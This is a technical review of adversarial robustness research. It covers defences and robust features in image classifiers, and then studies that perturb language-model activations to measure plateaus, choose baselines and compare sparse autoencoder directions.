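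Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, studied whether limiting an attack to certain features could prevent it from succeeding. Their features are separate groups of pixels, such as the segments of an image. In their game, one player picks a group and the other looks for the smallest change to its pixels that causes an error. The result is the distance to the nearest adversarial example if the players cooperate, or a measure of the features' robustness if the first player tries to prevent an error.

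To solve the game, Wu and colleagues assume a Lipschitz limit on how fast the network's output can change. This lets them check only a finite grid of inputs, with the error limited by the grid spacing. Their software computes upper and lower bounds that move closer together the longer it runs. Large images are still difficult, because even two possible values for each of 100 pixels give about 10³⁰ combinations. The method also treats each feature as a fixed group of pixels, so it doesn't apply directly to features that overlap or to arbitrary directions.

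### Unused directions and compressed features

Projection discards directions, and two theoretical results seem to conflict on whether this should help. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied training data that lie entirely within a subspace of the input. They used a network with one hidden layer and trained only that layer's weights. Each training step adds a combination of training inputs to a neuron's weights, so the part of the weights outside the data's subspace keeps its random starting values. The network therefore responds to changes to the input that never occur in the data.

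If d is the input dimension and ℓ is the number of dimensions outside the subspace, the gradient at right angles to the data is, with high probability, at least:

√(kℓ / (2md))

where k of the m neurons are active for the input. With half the neurons active and 93% of the dimensions outside the subspace, this is about 0.48, however long training lasts. For comparison, 216 principal components hold 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10 images, which leaves 93% of the dimensions outside them.

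A large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that a single small perturbation outside the subspace can reverse the network's decision on many inputs. This second theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), so for data the size of CIFAR-10 images in a 216-dimensional subspace, it covers only networks with at most eight hidden neurons. The gradient result has no such limit, but real images lie only approximately in a subspace.

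Starting with smaller random weights, or penalizing large weights during training, made the networks more robust to perturbations outside the subspace. Projecting the input onto the subspace would make them fully robust to these perturbations. Clean accuracy would not change if the data lay within the subspace, but attacks inside the subspace would still work.

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) attribute adversarial fragility to networks using too few directions. In their simplest example, d random points in d dimensions each belong to a different class. The points are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that chooses the nearest point withstands perturbations of up to about √(2d)/2, or about 39 when d = 3,072. Gao and colleagues proved that if a linear network gives each training point a score of exactly 1 for its own class and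 0 for the others, it can fail under a perturbation whose size does not grow with d.

Each class's weight vector must be at right angles to all the other d − 1 points, which leaves only one possible direction. A training point has a length of about 55 when d = 3,072, but its component along that direction is typically about 1. An attacker only has to cancel this small component. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression, because the score depends on a small part of the available information. They argue that many supposedly non-robust features are parts of robust ones and should not be removed.

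Much of this result comes from requiring scores of exactly zero. If each class's weight vector is instead its training point divided by d, the correct class still scores about 1, the wrong classes typically score about 0.02 in magnitude, and the classifier withstands perturbations of about 39, like the nearest-point classifier. A linear network can therefore solve this task robustly. Gao and colleagues report that their predictions match experiments on trained networks, but the example does not show that compression is the root cause of fragility in general.

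The two theorems are compatible because the data leave most dimensions empty in one and fill them all in the other. In both, the network responds strongly along a direction in which the data vary little. The theorems suggest different treatments for such a direction, because removing one that the data do not occupy loses no information about the data, whereas removing an informative one can make an attack easier. Suppose 100 features each average +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a classifier adds them up. Under an ℓ2 limit, an attacker must move an average input by 10 to reach the decision boundary, but by only 2 if the classifier keeps just four features. If the attacker can instead change every feature by up to ε, an average input reaches the boundary at ε = 1 with either classifier.

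## Learning robust features by training against attacks

The methods described so far leave a trained network's features unchanged or replace them with a fixed projection. Training against attacks changes the features, so an informative direction that is easy to attack may become more stable.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Adversarial training, in the form Madry and colleagues made standard, uses the loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

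minimize over the weights: average over the data of the maximum over δ of loss(x + δ, y)

Each training step first attacks the images with PGD, then updates the weights using the attacked versions. Ilyas and colleagues used seven attack steps on CIFAR-10, so each update took about eight forward and backward passes instead of one.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximum has an exact solution. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, the worst perturbation lowers the score for the correct class, y(w · x + b), by ε‖w‖. Adversarial training therefore penalizes large weights on directions with little spread, which is why it reduced the weight on direction B in the two-class example.

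A deep network's training loss depends only on its final output, so high robust accuracy does not show whether the readings at a given layer became more stable or the later layers became less sensitive to changes in them.

### Feature purification

In *Feature Purification* (2020), Allen-Zhu and Li proposed that adversarial training mainly cleans up features that ordinary training has already found. In their account, an ordinarily trained neuron's weight vector points mostly towards one meaningful pattern but also contains small amounts of very many others, which adversarial training removes.

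Suppose a neuron gives a weight of 1 to its main pattern and ±0.05 to each of 10,000 other patterns, all at right angles to one another. An ordinary image contains perhaps 20 of the others, each with strength 1. Their contributions mostly cancel, shifting the neuron's input by about 0.22. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 can add a little of every pattern, with signs chosen so that their effects add up, and shift the input by 2.55. If the neuron responded only to its main pattern, the same attack could shift its input by only 0.5.

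Allen-Zhu and Li tested the idea on one layer at a time. They froze all earlier layers at robust weights, then trained the chosen layer and all later ones against attacks for 50 passes through the data, then on unaltered images, and finally against attacks again. After the training on unaltered images, robust accuracy was 0%, although the frozen layers still computed the same robust features. Later layers can evidently amplify whatever instability remains, so finding stable directions in an early layer does not make a network robust.

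### The robust dataset

Ilyas and colleagues asked whether ordinary training would produce a robust network if the images contained only robust features. They built such a dataset from CIFAR-10:

1. Train a network against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5.
2. For each training image x, record the robust network's penultimate activations, g(x).
3. Pick another training image at random as a starting point.
4. Change its pixels by gradient descent for 1,000 steps to bring its activations as close as possible to g(x).
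5. Give the result the label of x.

Matching the whole activation vector preserves its component along every direction in that layer. The starting image's class is unrelated to the new label, so whatever remains of that image should not help predict the label. This assumes that gradient descent doesn't accidentally add other useful patterns.

They then trained new networks in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images. As a control, they also rebuilt the images using an ordinary network's activations.

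| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack of 0.25 | ℓ2 attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Training on the two rebuilt datasets gave similar clean accuracy, but only the robust one gave any real robustness. Starting the robust images from random noise instead of another image raised robust accuracy to 29.4% at a perturbation size of 0.5. The results held for network designs other than the one used to build the data, so the images did not simply encode one network's weights.

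Other researchers have disputed how much robustness this dataset provides. *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement and the Relationship Between Low- and High-Dimensional Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the robustness extends to ℓ∞ PGD attacks and to three network designs, but not to an ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) reports a more serious problem with a version of the dataset built from a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Networks trained on this version resisted PGD well, but all of them failed against AutoAttack.

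AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Three use gradients, and the fourth, Square, uses only the network's outputs. When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), it found robust accuracies more than 10 points below the published figures in 13 of 49 cases, and more than 30 points below in eight.

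Ilyas and colleagues had tried up to 2,500 PGD steps and a second gradient attack, and accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.25 levelled off at about 48%. But more steps do not help if the gradients are misleading. The AutoAttack failure occurred on a remade ℓ∞ dataset, so it does not directly refute the ℓ2 figures, but it makes them doubtful. The contrast with the control still supports the narrower claim that the training data affect how fragile a network's features are.

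*Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022) built such a dataset by optimizing the images directly for robustness instead of copying a robust network's features. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training on the optimized images gave 59.5% robust accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.25, compared with 9.9% for the original images, while clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.6%. The paper also includes an example in which ordinary training on a robust classifier's adversarial images produces a fragile classifier.

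### Robust and brittle features in the same units

Springer and colleagues used the same rebuilding method to make the test images for their entanglement experiment, and treated each unit in the penultimate layer as a feature. On CIFAR-10, their strictest control gave results only slightly above chance. The evidence is stronger on ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine classes. Classifiers that learned only from brittle features scored 24% to 31% on images containing only robust features, where chance is 11%. When the robust features in the training data pointed to the wrong class, the score was still 22% to 24%.

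Units that learned to detect brittle patterns therefore also respond to the larger patterns that robust networks use. The experiment measures the accuracy of whole networks, so it does not show which units respond to both kinds of pattern or how strongly they respond to each.

Springer and colleagues also predicted that images made to fool a robust classifier would often fool ordinary ones, because changing a large pattern also changes the small parts that ordinary networks respond to. Their tests confirmed that attacks made on robust classifiers transfer better than attacks made on ordinary ones.

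### Learning a mask or a scale for each channel

Several defences learn which parts of a layer are reliable. They usually work on channels. Each channel is the set of activations that a convolutional network computes by applying one filter at every position in an image. Two methods from 2021, CAS and CIFS, suppress channels that seem unreliable, and they do this separately for each input. Later methods try to repair these channels instead, because the channels may still carry useful information.

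*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, from June 2026, describes a method called A3 that rescales every channel. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Average each channel over all positions, then multiply the averages by a learned matrix to get one score per channel.
2. Turn the scores into a mask that marks some channels. A smooth approximation to a yes-or-no choice allows gradients to pass through this step during training.
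3. Add up the absolute activations over all channels to get s₁, and over the marked channels to get s₂.
4. Compute f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁).
5. Multiply the marked channels by 1 − f and the others by f.

If s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 100, f is about 0.67, so the marked channels shrink to about a third of their size and the others to about two thirds. During training, A3 also makes an amplified copy of the channels by multiplying the marked ones by 1 + f and the others by 2 − f. One extra loss term penalizes the network if an attacked image produces a higher error with the shrunken channels than with the amplified ones. Another pulls the class scores of attacked and clean images together after shrinking and pushes them away from the amplified scores. After training, A3 uses only the shrunken channels to make predictions.

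The researchers tested A3 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with two network designs and three kinds of adversarial training. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, A3 improved robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 to 4.3 points across all 18 combinations, while CAS and CIFS lowered it in all of them.

For a small network on CIFAR-10, gains under 20-step PGD were much larger than under AutoAttack. The researchers' further tests help to explain why:

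| Version | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| A3 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 47.3% |
| A3 with rescaling switched off after training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 46.7% |
| A3 with marked channels set to zero | 85.0% | 51.0% | 46.6% |
| A3 trained with a hard yes-or-no mask | 83.9% | 52.2% | 46.8% |

Switching off the rescaling removes about seven of the 9.5 points gained under PGD, but only about half a point of the three gained under AutoAttack. Most of the gain under AutoAttack, the stronger test, therefore comes from changes the extra training made to the rest of the network. The rescaling probably makes PGD's gradients less useful without making the network much harder to fool. Setting the marked channels to zero has almost no effect compared with switching off the rescaling, so the mask seems to pick out channels the network hardly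 needs.

The researchers checked for misleading gradients in three ways. Accuracy fell as they gave PGD more steps and as they allowed larger perturbations, and the Square attack was weaker than the gradient attacks. These checks rule out severe cases, but the researchers did not try an adaptive attack designed around the module. An obvious one would create adversarial images with the rescaling switched off, then test them with it on.

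### Aligning gradients with activations

Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, train networks to be sensitive along only one direction per input. At each chosen layer, they compute the cosine of the angle between the activation vector F and the gradient of the loss with respect to F. They add a penalty of β(1 − cosine) to the training loss, where β sets the penalty's strength. If the cosine is 1, the gradient is parallel to F, so to first order, small movements at right angles to F do not change the loss.

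This direction differs from one input to the next, so the method does not find a fixed robust subspace. The method also doesn't limit the gradient's length. At perfect alignment, lengthening F is the small change that raises the loss fastest, which counts against Lin and colleagues' argument that moving along F is harmless because it mostly strengthens features already present.

On CIFAR-10 images that all the compared networks classified correctly, DeepDefense had 74.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 24.6% for adversarial training. Under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, the figures were 57.8% and 42.5%. When APGD targeted particular wrong classes, DeepDefense's accuracy fell to 19.4%, below adversarial training's 28.0%. A large lead that disappears under a stronger attack usually means that the weaker attacks missed existing adversarial examples.

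The paper's AutoAttack results are inconclusive because they show 86% robust accuracy even for the undefended network. APGD alone reduced that network's accuracy to 0.12%, and AutoAttack includes APGD, so the AutoAttack test must have gone wrong. The alignment in the first three layers was also weaker on the test set, at 0.54, than on the training set, at about 0.94.

### Units and arbitrary directions

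A mask on units cannot separate stable from unstable information when the same units carry both. Suppose one unit's activation is s + u and another's is s − u, where s is informative and stable and u is noise that an attacker can shift by 2. The attack shifts the two units by 2 in opposite directions, so removing one leaves the other just as easy to attack. Shrinking a unit shrinks its stable and unstable parts together. Projecting the activations onto the direction (0.71, 0.71) cancels u and leaves 1.41s, which the attack cannot change.

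Entanglement makes such cases likely, but working with units has practical advantages. A3 adds only about 0.27 million parameters to a network of 11.2 million. In a convolutional network, the nonlinear function also acts on each unit separately, so the units are less arbitrary coordinates than those of a transformer's residual stream. A sensible compromise would be to learn a rotation before the mask, then use AutoAttack to compare this version with a mask on the original units.

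### Reusing robust features on new tasks

Salman and colleagues reported in 2020 that ImageNet classifiers trained against attacks are often more accurate on unaltered images than ordinary ones when reused for other image classification tasks, although they are less accurate on ImageNet itself. Their robustness may not carry over if the later layers then train on unaltered images, as Allen-Zhu and Li's middle stage showed. The accuracy comparison may also not hold for current image models trained on far more data.

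### Adversarial examples as interference

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that vulnerability comes at least partly from storing more features than a layer has dimensions. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction fᵢ, the reading along another feature's direction fⱼ is:

fⱼ · z = aⱼ + sum over i ≠ j of aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ)

Few features are active on ordinary inputs, so the sum of their contributions is small, and a network can learn to filter it out. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing each sign so that the contributions add up.

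Suppose an attack can change the list of feature strengths by a vector of length ε. If N feature directions are spread evenly over d dimensions, the attack can shift the strength along each one by up to ε√(N/d). With 25 features per dimension, this shift is five times as large as with features at right angles. The arithmetic resembles that of Allen-Zhu and Li's mixtures, but a network can remove a mixture without giving up any features, whereas reducing superposition in a layer of fixed size means storing fewer features.

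Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Superposition increased when features were active less often, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Vulnerability dipped when pairs of features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the networks they compared, the average interference between features was about half as large after this training.

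For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet classifiers that Salman and colleagues had trained against ℓ2 attacks of different sizes. Nobody can count a real network's features directly, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which approximate activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. With the same number of active directions, SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number of active SAE directions from 126 to 351, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

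Gorton and Lewis say reduced superposition is the only explanation they know of for the better reconstruction. Adversarial training may instead discard brittle features, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect. The activations would then carry less information and be easier to reconstruct, even if the remaining directions overlapped as much as before. The extra active directions under PGD may arise partly because SAEs describe unusual activations poorly. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change superposition alone in a real network, so the experiment does not show how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

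Another result from Ilyas and colleagues is harder to explain by interference alone. They altered images so that a network would classify them as a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the images with that class. A new network trained on them classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the perturbations must contain information about the class. Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks activate combinations of features that are useful. This would help a second network only if its features overlapped in similar ways. Ilyas and colleagues also describe perturbations that Preetum Nakkiran designed in 2019 not to transfer between networks. A new network could not learn to classify well from these perturbations, which fit the idea of interference more easily.

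The superposition account predicts that features whose directions overlap least with the others will have the smallest reachable shifts, even if their variances are the same. One could test this by attacking the readings along an SAE's directions and comparing each shift with that direction's total squared overlap with the others. The account also suggests that removing a few fragile directions will not protect the rest, because the interference along a kept direction comes from small contributions by many features.

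## Perturbing the activations of a language model

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but a prompt consists of whole tokens, and replacing even one can change its meaning. Researchers therefore often perturb a language model's activations instead. Perturbing activations tests sensitivity but doesn't show whether readings are stable.

### The protocol

Experiments differ in their details but mostly follow the same steps:

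1. Run the model on a short prompt and record the residual-stream activation a at one layer, usually for the last token.
2. Choose a direction d.
3. Move a along d by a small amount.
4. Put the altered activation back in place of a and run the remaining layers.
5. Measure how far the result is from that of the original run.
6. Repeat with larger movements and other prompts, and plot the change against the size of the movement.

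The simplest movement is a straight one, from a to a + αd, where α is the length. The alternative is to rotate the activation by an angle α, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do:

a(α) = cos(α) · a + sin(α) · ‖a‖ · d⊥ / ‖d⊥‖

Here d⊥ is the component of d perpendicular to a. Rotation keeps the activation's length constant. This helps because most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so a change in length can hide or exaggerate the effect of a change in direction.

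For step 5, researchers use either the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities or the ordinary (ℓ2) distance between the two activations at a late layer. KL divergence can make a plateau appear where there is none, because it grows with the square of a small movement and so starts out flat even if every layer is linear. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports a step-like KL curve even when the perturbation is applied just before the final conversion to token scores, where no layers remain to dampen the change. The ℓ2 distance doesn't have this problem, since it grows in proportion to small movements.

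The plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation at which the response exceeds a threshold, reduces each curve to one number. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one threshold for all directions, but the least sensitive directions never reached it and the most sensitive ones crossed it almost immediately. They switched to a separate threshold for each pair of directions. They took the largest response for each direction in the pair and set the threshold at half the smaller of the two. This works well for comparing the directions within a pair, but angles from different pairs are not directly comparable.

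### Plateaus and their boundaries

Heimersheim and Mendel used ten-token prompts and an early layer of the smallest version of GPT-2. When they rotated a real activation in random directions, the KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. Activations drawn at random from a normal distribution had no such flat region around them.

A rotation of 40° is a large movement. It shifts an activation by about 0.68 times its length. Giglemiani and colleagues report a typical length of about 56 at this layer, so the shift is about 38, close to the average distance of 40 they measured between two real activations.

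In *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, Nonaka (2026) defines the plateau around an activation as the connected region of activations whose outputs stay within a chosen distance r of the original output. A larger r gives a larger plateau, so a plateau's size means little without the value of r. Every continuous network, even an untrained one, has a plateau of some size around every activation. The claims worth testing are therefore that plateaus are wider around real activations than around other points, and that the output changes abruptly at their edges.

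Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied the edges of stable regions. They took two prompts that differ only in the last token, recorded both activations after the first layer, and replaced one with a series of points on the straight line to the other. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output of a small Qwen2 model stayed almost constant at first, changed sharply near the middle, then stayed almost constant again. For two prompts about a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed steadily along the whole line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the first two activations lie in different stable regions and that the other two probably share one.

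They then repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts and models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from the OLMo and Qwen2 families. The median jump was sharper in larger models. The curves were nearly straight before training and became steeper during it. Steeper median curves could mean that the boundaries had sharpened or that more pairs had ended up in separate regions. Two-dimensional slices through three real activations suggest that both happen, because boundaries became sharper during training and some regions seemed to split.

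Stable regions also seem to be much larger than the regions in which a network is linear. A line between two dissimilar prompts typically crossed one visible boundary, but hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer switched sign along it. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

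### Choosing a baseline

A direction is only sensitive or insensitive relative to other directions, and choosing which ones to compare it with has been the most troublesome part of the protocol. The obvious baseline is an isotropic random direction, which is equally likely to point anywhere. This baseline does not account for the fact that real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and that later layers probably respond mostly to the directions with the most variation.

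Suppose a layer has 768 dimensions, as in the smallest GPT-2, and later layers respond only to movements within 50 of them, which hold 90% of the variance. An isotropic random direction has about 6.5% of its squared length in those 50 dimensions, or 26% of its length. A random direction with the same covariance as the data has about 95% of its length there, so a step of the same size moves the activations 3.7 times as far within those dimensions. Almost any direction computed from real activations would therefore seem to have an unusually large effect when compared with an isotropic one.

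Lee and Heimersheim compared five kinds of direction. In the table, a is the original activation, r is a real activation from other text, and c is a random vector drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

| Direction | Formula | Uses the real covariance | Subtracts the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | random unit vector | No | No |
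| Covariance-matched difference | c − a | Yes | Yes |
| Real difference | r − a | Yes | Yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | c₁ − c₂ | Yes | No |
| Real mixture | r₁ − r₂ | Yes | No |

Heimersheim and Mendel originally compared r − a with c − a, and Lee and Heimersheim's correction replaces both with mixtures. Moving halfway from the original activation a to r gives 0.5a + 0.5r, which halves the strength of every feature in a. Adding a multiple of r₁ − r₂ keeps a intact and adds other features to it. If an activation is a constant plus a sum of feature directions, the constant cancels in r₁ − r₂, leaving a mixture of features, some with negative strength. Adding this mixture is a fairer comparison for adding a single feature direction, which doesn't subtract a either.

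Lee and Heimersheim perturbed layer 6 of the same model at about two million token positions, with steps up to 101 long. The average distance between two real activations in that layer is about 82. Both kinds of difference changed the output more than the corresponding mixtures did. Covariance-matched mixtures had clearly more effect than isotropic directions and only slightly less than real mixtures.

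The correction does not fully explain the original result. Both of Heimersheim and Mendel's directions subtract a, so the subtraction alone should not favour one of them. The result may instead depend on where the path ends. A path along r − a ends at an activation that the model produces for real text, while c − a and r₁ − r₂ lead to points that the model might not produce for any text.

Rotation also removes the flaw, because the subtracted part is parallel to a and drops out of d⊥. All rotations by the same angle therefore weaken the original activation equally. Heimersheim and Mendel also found the gap between real and random directions when they rotated activations, so the correction weakens their claim but doesn't refute it. Rotating towards r, c and both kinds of mixture in a single experiment would help to separate the effect of the destination from the effect of the direction.

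Newer experiments use stricter controls. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim build many of their candidate features by averaging the differences between at least 30 pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Their strictest baseline applies the same calculation to 30 random pairs of activations, which have no shared concept. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) draws directions from the whole space, from a random subspace, and from a subspace of the same size spanned by the leading principal directions. The random subspace helps show whether an effect comes from using the principal directions or only from using fewer dimensions.

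### Directions from sparse autoencoders

The better baseline changed the interpretation of an earlier result about SAEs. Replacing a GPT-2 activation with an SAE's inexact reconstruction had changed the model's predictions much more than an isotropic random step of the same length, which suggested that SAEs were losing something especially important. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced this result, then found that steps along covariance-matched or real mixtures usually changed the predictions about as much as the reconstruction did. The effects were nearly equal at layer 6, though the match varied between layers.

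*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* gives another reason not to use isotropic noise as the comparison. A linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector, so the errors have a good deal of structure.

Lee and Heimersheim also moved activations along individual SAE directions, choosing ones that were inactive in the given text. All of these had more effect than isotropic directions, but whether they had more effect than covariance-matched mixtures depended on the SAE, and mostly on its L0, the average number of directions it uses per activation. Directions from SAEs with a lower L0 had a larger effect. An earlier write-up by Lee and Heimersheim suggests that these directions may simply lie closer to the leading principal directions, in which case their larger effect would not show that sparser SAEs find features the model relies on more. Comparing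 each SAE direction with random directions of the same variance would test this.

At an L0 of about 30, directions from purely end-to-end SAEs had the least effect on the model's output of the three types tested. Directions from a version also trained to match later activations had less effect than those from an ordinary SAE for short steps, and the gap shrank for longer ones. These results are surprising because end-to-end training penalizes changes to the model's output, whereas an ordinary SAE is trained only to reproduce the activation, so one would expect end-to-end SAEs to find directions with more effect on the output.

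When Lee and Heimersheim extended the reconstruction errors of end-to-end SAEs, the model's output barely changed until the errors reached a length of about 50, then changed rapidly. They suggest that the purely end-to-end SAE keeps the output stable by using parts of the space that real activations seldom occupy. If so, this would help minimize its training loss but make its directions a poor guide to the features the model uses. Comparing SAEs at equal L0 may also be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs then preserve more of the model's performance.

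### Building activations from SAE directions

If activations are just sums of SAE directions, it should be possible to build artificial activations that behave like real ones. Giglemiani and colleagues tried this at an early layer of the smallest version of GPT-2. Their simpler method replaces each active direction in a real activation with another that is active about equally often, keeping the strengths the same. Their more careful method also preserves the angle between each direction and the strongest one.

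They first moved real activations towards various targets and recorded the length at which the late-layer distance rose most steeply:

| Target | Average length at steepest rise |
|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 |
| SAE directions, angles preserved | 21.7 |
| SAE directions, frequency only | 24.8 |
| Covariance-matched random | 26.2 |

The careful recipe, which preserves angles, looks almost as good as a real activation, but part of its advantage comes from its targets being closer to the original activation than the frequency-matched ones. Moving toward a target subtracts the original activation, and a step of a given length removes more of it when the target is closer. When Giglemiani and colleagues instead measured how far along the path the steepest rise occurred, the two recipes were nearly equal, at 56% and 57%, compared with 52% for real targets and 65% for random ones.

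Next they moved from the artificial activations towards random ones to measure how wide the plateaus were. Real activations had the widest plateaus. Artificial activations with preserved angles had plateaus about as wide as those of covariance-matched random vectors, and frequency-matched ones had the narrowest. Errors in the SAE's reconstruction explained little of the gap. So a plausible sum of feature directions is not enough to produce a plateau like a real activation's, at least with these methods at one layer of a small model.

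In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from larger models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B). They drew a circle centred on the origin through two activations and passed every point on it through several layers. At each point they measured the speed, or how far the layers' output moves per unit of angle. Two real activations were in separate slow regions with a fast region between them, while two covariance-matched random vectors were generally in the same slow region.

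The height of the barrier distinguished real from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The speed at the activation itself did not distinguish them, so in these models low local sensitivity does not distinguish real activations from random ones with matching covariance.

### How plateaus build up over the layers

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) investigated which parts of a transformer produce this pattern. They interpolated between pairs of prompts in GPT-2 Large, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and recorded the result at every later layer. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary between them sharper. The number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement mattered most, although early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

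A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) applies a nonlinear function to each token separately. To find out which part caused the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the output of one part at its average over the interpolation and let the other vary. Fixing the attention outputs had little effect on the curves, but fixing the MLP outputs eliminated the plateaus. A version of the model without layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream, had almost the same plateaus as the original, so rescaling is not essential either.

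They then computed the Jacobian of each MLP along the path. Its overall size peaked at the boundary, so a small change moves an activation a lot near the boundary but only a little on a plateau. These effects roughly multiply from layer to layer.

Modest effects in each layer can add up to a sharp boundary. Suppose a point lies a fraction t of the way from activation A to activation B, and each layer moves it to the fraction 3t² − 2t³. The slope of this function is zero at both ends and 1.5 in the middle. A point that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.22, 0.12, 0.04 and then 0.005, so after four layers it has nearly reached A. Two points on either side of the middle move apart, and the slope of ten layers combined is 1.5¹⁰ at the middle, or about 58.

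The freezing experiment shows that changes in MLP output are necessary for plateaus in GPT-2 Large, but it does not rule out other causes elsewhere. Shinkle has since pointed out that attention can also produce plateau-like outputs, because it strongly favours the highest-scoring token. The overall size of a Jacobian combines sensitivity along all directions, so measuring sensitivity only along the interpolation path would be a more direct test. Finlayson and colleagues report that MLPs are the main source of the effect in their experiments too.

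Other evidence suggests that later layers actively undo perturbations. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) adds a vector to the residual stream and reports that the angle between the altered and original streams shrinks over later layers.

The difference between the two streams along the added direction decays roughly exponentially in absolute terms, as well as shrinking relative to the streams, so later layers must be cancelling part of it. The relative decline alone would be weak evidence of cancellation, because later layers add large vectors to both streams, which makes any fixed difference relatively smaller.

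These findings don't establish why models have plateaus. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think plateaus may reflect the correction of interference between features, but they also consider a general robustness that comes from training, or a mechanism that returns activations to the region that real text produces. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post argued that the post's results could arise without superposition.

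### Checking a claim that a direction is robust

These checks apply to any claim that a language model withstands movement along a direction:

1. Ask whether the claim is about sensitivity or stable readings. A claim about stable readings needs tests with altered text.
2. Look for the layer, the token position, the type of movement and the place of measurement. Results with different numbers of layers in between are not comparable, since plateaus flatten with depth.
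3. Ask for the whole curve. A direction can look harmless at a length of 40 and do severe damage at 60, as the errors of end-to-end SAEs do.
4. Check that the plateau also appears in the ℓ2 distance at a late layer if the main result uses KL divergence.
5. Compare the direction with covariance-matched mixtures, and with random differences that went through the same averaging. Beating an isotropic direction proves very little.
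6. Make sure that either all of the directions subtract the original activation or none do, and that differences in distance to the target do not explain the result.
7. Look at individual prompts as well as the average. Lee and Heimersheim found that the pattern in their averages was less clear-cut in single curves.
8. Check that the model uses the direction at all, by replacing the reading with its average, as with classifiers.
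9. Repeat the test on another layer and another model family, because much of the detailed evidence comes from GPT-2.

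## Testing whether language models treat feature directions differently

The activation plateaus in language models could be a sign that later layers remove small errors from the activations. In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a more specific version of this idea, that models correct errors to protect their features. If so, a model's output should respond more to movement along a feature's direction than to movement in a generic direction.

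### Why computing in superposition calls for error correction

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how a network could compute with features in superposition as well as store them. In the main task, each of m features is either on or off, only a few are on at once, and the network must determine whether both features in each pair are on. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons.

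Their more efficient design connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and makes it respond only if at least two of them are on. The average output of the neurons connected to both features A and B indicates whether both are on. *Compressed Computation* (2025) explains that the network can reuse the same weights for unrelated calculations because few features are on at once. This reuse introduces a small error. If 50 neurons are connected to both A and B, and two of them are also connected to C, then turning on A and C gives an average of 0.04 instead of the correct 0.

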